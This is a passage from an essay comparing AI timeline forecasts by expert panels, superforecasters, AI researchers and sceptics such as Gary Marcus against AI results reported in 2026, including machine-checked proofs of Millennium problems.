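The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel is better evidence of how such people react. In the summer of 2025 the institute asked the panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. It repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who responded both times.

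| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters had started well below the experts and revised in the direction of the evidence, closing about half of the gap. But about 74% of individuals stayed within a point of their earlier answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point. The comparison may understate the effect of the gold medal, because some panellists probably gave their first answer after hearing about it.

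In the same wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Newspapers might report 2050 as the experts' date for AGI, but it leaves out the 20% chance of AGI arriving later or never. To reach an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to be

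50% / 80% = 62.5%

which falls halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, or around 2057. The superforecasters' conditional median was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. In 2022 superforecasters had been much more sceptical than experts about AI on every question in the tournament table.

Even some of these newer forecasts were too slow. When the spring survey opened, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took a skilled person about an hour and a half, by METR's measurements. The median superforecaster expected that length to reach 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In October Todd thought his own forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track.

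Other forecasts were also too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that AI would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd says AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

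Superforecasters underestimated AI in 2022 and still underestimated it after revising their views. The economic forecasters in Nordhaus's study were similarly slow to revise their forecasts, and critics accuse believers in near-term AGI of the same fault.

### Four waves of AI researchers

AI Impacts, the group led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2016 the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. *2022 AI expert survey results* put the date at 2059, and later analyses of the same survey give 2060. The forecast moved only a year or two earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, in the 2023 survey.

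ChatGPT appeared between those two waves, and the surveys are good evidence that opinion in the field moved. But 738 people answered in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, so at least 73% of the second group had not taken part in the first. This makes the surveys weak evidence about how any individual responds to a surprise.

The wording of the question affected forecasts even more than the year it was asked. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task was 69 years earlier than the date for machines being able to do every occupation. Yet both questions concern what is feasible, and a machine that is better than people at every task should be able to do every job.

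*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that to turn the answers into a date, analysts must also choose how to fit a probability curve to a few figures from each respondent and how to combine thousands of curves. Adamczewski's own analysis gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Because that range spans 55 years, only an extraordinary event could soon prove the researchers wrong about AGI.

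Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, cites a March 2025 survey by AAAI, a professional association for AI researchers. In it, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Sceptics often quote this figure, which measures opinion about a method and gives no date for AGI. Since then companies have relied on reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for agents as well as larger training runs. Whether people see this progress as a departure from scaling or a continuation of it may depend on whether they doubted that size alone would be enough.

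The 2024 survey wave, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, contains a prediction that has already failed. More than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In the month that the survey came out, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. In October it released 377 further results, most of them from a single prompt. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, had been the most famous open problem in mathematics.

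The forecasts look very poor in hindsight.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem of this kind in about 2054 |
| Median expert on the LEAP panel, 2025 | 60% chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040 |
| Todd | 7% chance by the end of 2027 |
| Forecasters in mid-November 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis falls in 2035 |

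The panel's 60%, from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), leaves only about 5% for the period up to September 2026 if it is spread evenly over the years to 2040. The experts disagreed widely. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave 81% or more, while another quarter gave 30% or less. The last row is a remark by Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

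Todd called his own figure "woefully off". He explained that he had expected new insights to be much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers, and had not foreseen how quickly it would master those problems. This is a clear case of revision, since he published the old number, admitted the error and identified the assumption behind it.

Others can check Alpöge's proof without trusting him, because it consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask in such cases. They covered whether the theorem as written in Lean means what mathematicians mean by it, whether the code compiles and proves that theorem, and whether it depends on a bug in Lean. The Lean community ran the corresponding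 checks within a day and certified the proof, but no comparable list of questions exists for AGI.

Some critics accept that the proof passed its checks but don't consider it an achievement. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, and that 17 million lines of code meet neither requirement. Since the four-colour theorem in 1976, philosophers have debated whether an unreadable computer proof is really a proof, so the objection is not new, although announcing a stricter definition just after a machine has met the usual one looks like reinterpretation. The objection also has no bearing on forecasts that AI could not settle such questions at all.

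### Gary Marcus and other sceptics

Gary Marcus, the AI critic who offered to bet against Elon Musk, has made several checkable predictions. The table also includes two other researchers who have doubted that AGI is near or that language models will lead to it.

| Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Marcus, April 2024: AI will not be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 | Correct |
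| Marcus, 2024: methods that can verify answers will help mathematics more than other fields | Correct so far |
| Marcus, end of 2024: ten tasks, set with Miles Brundage, to be judged at the end of 2027 | Open; in September he counted about none solved |
| Marcus, July 2025: a forecast of great AI progress in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | Wrong |
| Ege Erdil, 2025: AGI is several decades away | Open |
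| François Chollet, 2024: the focus on language models has set AGI back by five to ten years | Not testable |

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made the forecast that Marcus dismissed as fantasy. Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw what AI would do in mathematics.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, published two days after the proof's release, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means AGI has arrived. He points out that an exceptional mathematician guided Claude for months, and that the two relied on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, which other fields lack. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which led to little else.

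He still applies the ten tasks he wrote down in 2024 and never said that proving a famous theorem would count, so he has not changed his standard for AGI. His point about human guidance is fair for the Riemann hypothesis, but it is much weaker for the October results, most of which needed only one prompt. The comparison with chess is also strained, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software.

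In the same post, Marcus recalls his successful prediction about verifiable fields but not his remark about fantasy. Musk has the same habit of leaving out his misses. Marcus could easily have acknowledged that, although he was right about which field would benefit most, he was wrong about how much.

Yudkowsky agrees with Marcus that verification made the difference, but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks the methods behind the proof should work for "anything you can definitely test", including improvements to AI. Marcus replies, in effect, that medicine, business and robotics have nothing like Lean. Who is right therefore depends on how much valuable work has answers that a machine can easily check, and on whether an AI that excels at such work can learn to do the rest on its own. Results in mathematics alone can't settle either question.

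Erdil's case shows why someone can keep a long forecast after a run of surprises. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted 2025 progress only slightly better than people who expected it by 2030, and the difference was not statistically significant. Someone can forecast test scores accurately and still think that AI with high scores will take decades to transform the economy. In November 2026 Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, which is sooner than "several decades" suggests. He has probably moved his forecast earlier, though he may have been describing two different milestones.

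Chollet's claim, which Voss reports, can't fail in this way. Nobody can observe how close AGI would be if researchers had neglected language models, so he could still be right even if AGI arrived next year.

### Whether AI has reached AGI

Sceptics were much more accurate about the economy than about mathematics. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Those who predicted slow change in society were right on this point, but the result is weak evidence about capability, since companies can take years to reorganize around a new technology.

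The mathematical results are far from settling the matter under the LEAP panel's definition of AGI. The definition requires a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. Mathematics is one occupation among hundreds, so a system could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fall short because it failed at bookkeeping. A system could also meet the definition without ever proving a famous theorem.

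Even with such a detailed definition, the panel's question depends on whether more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that one person, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%. Their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83 if he does, and both below 0.01 if he does not.
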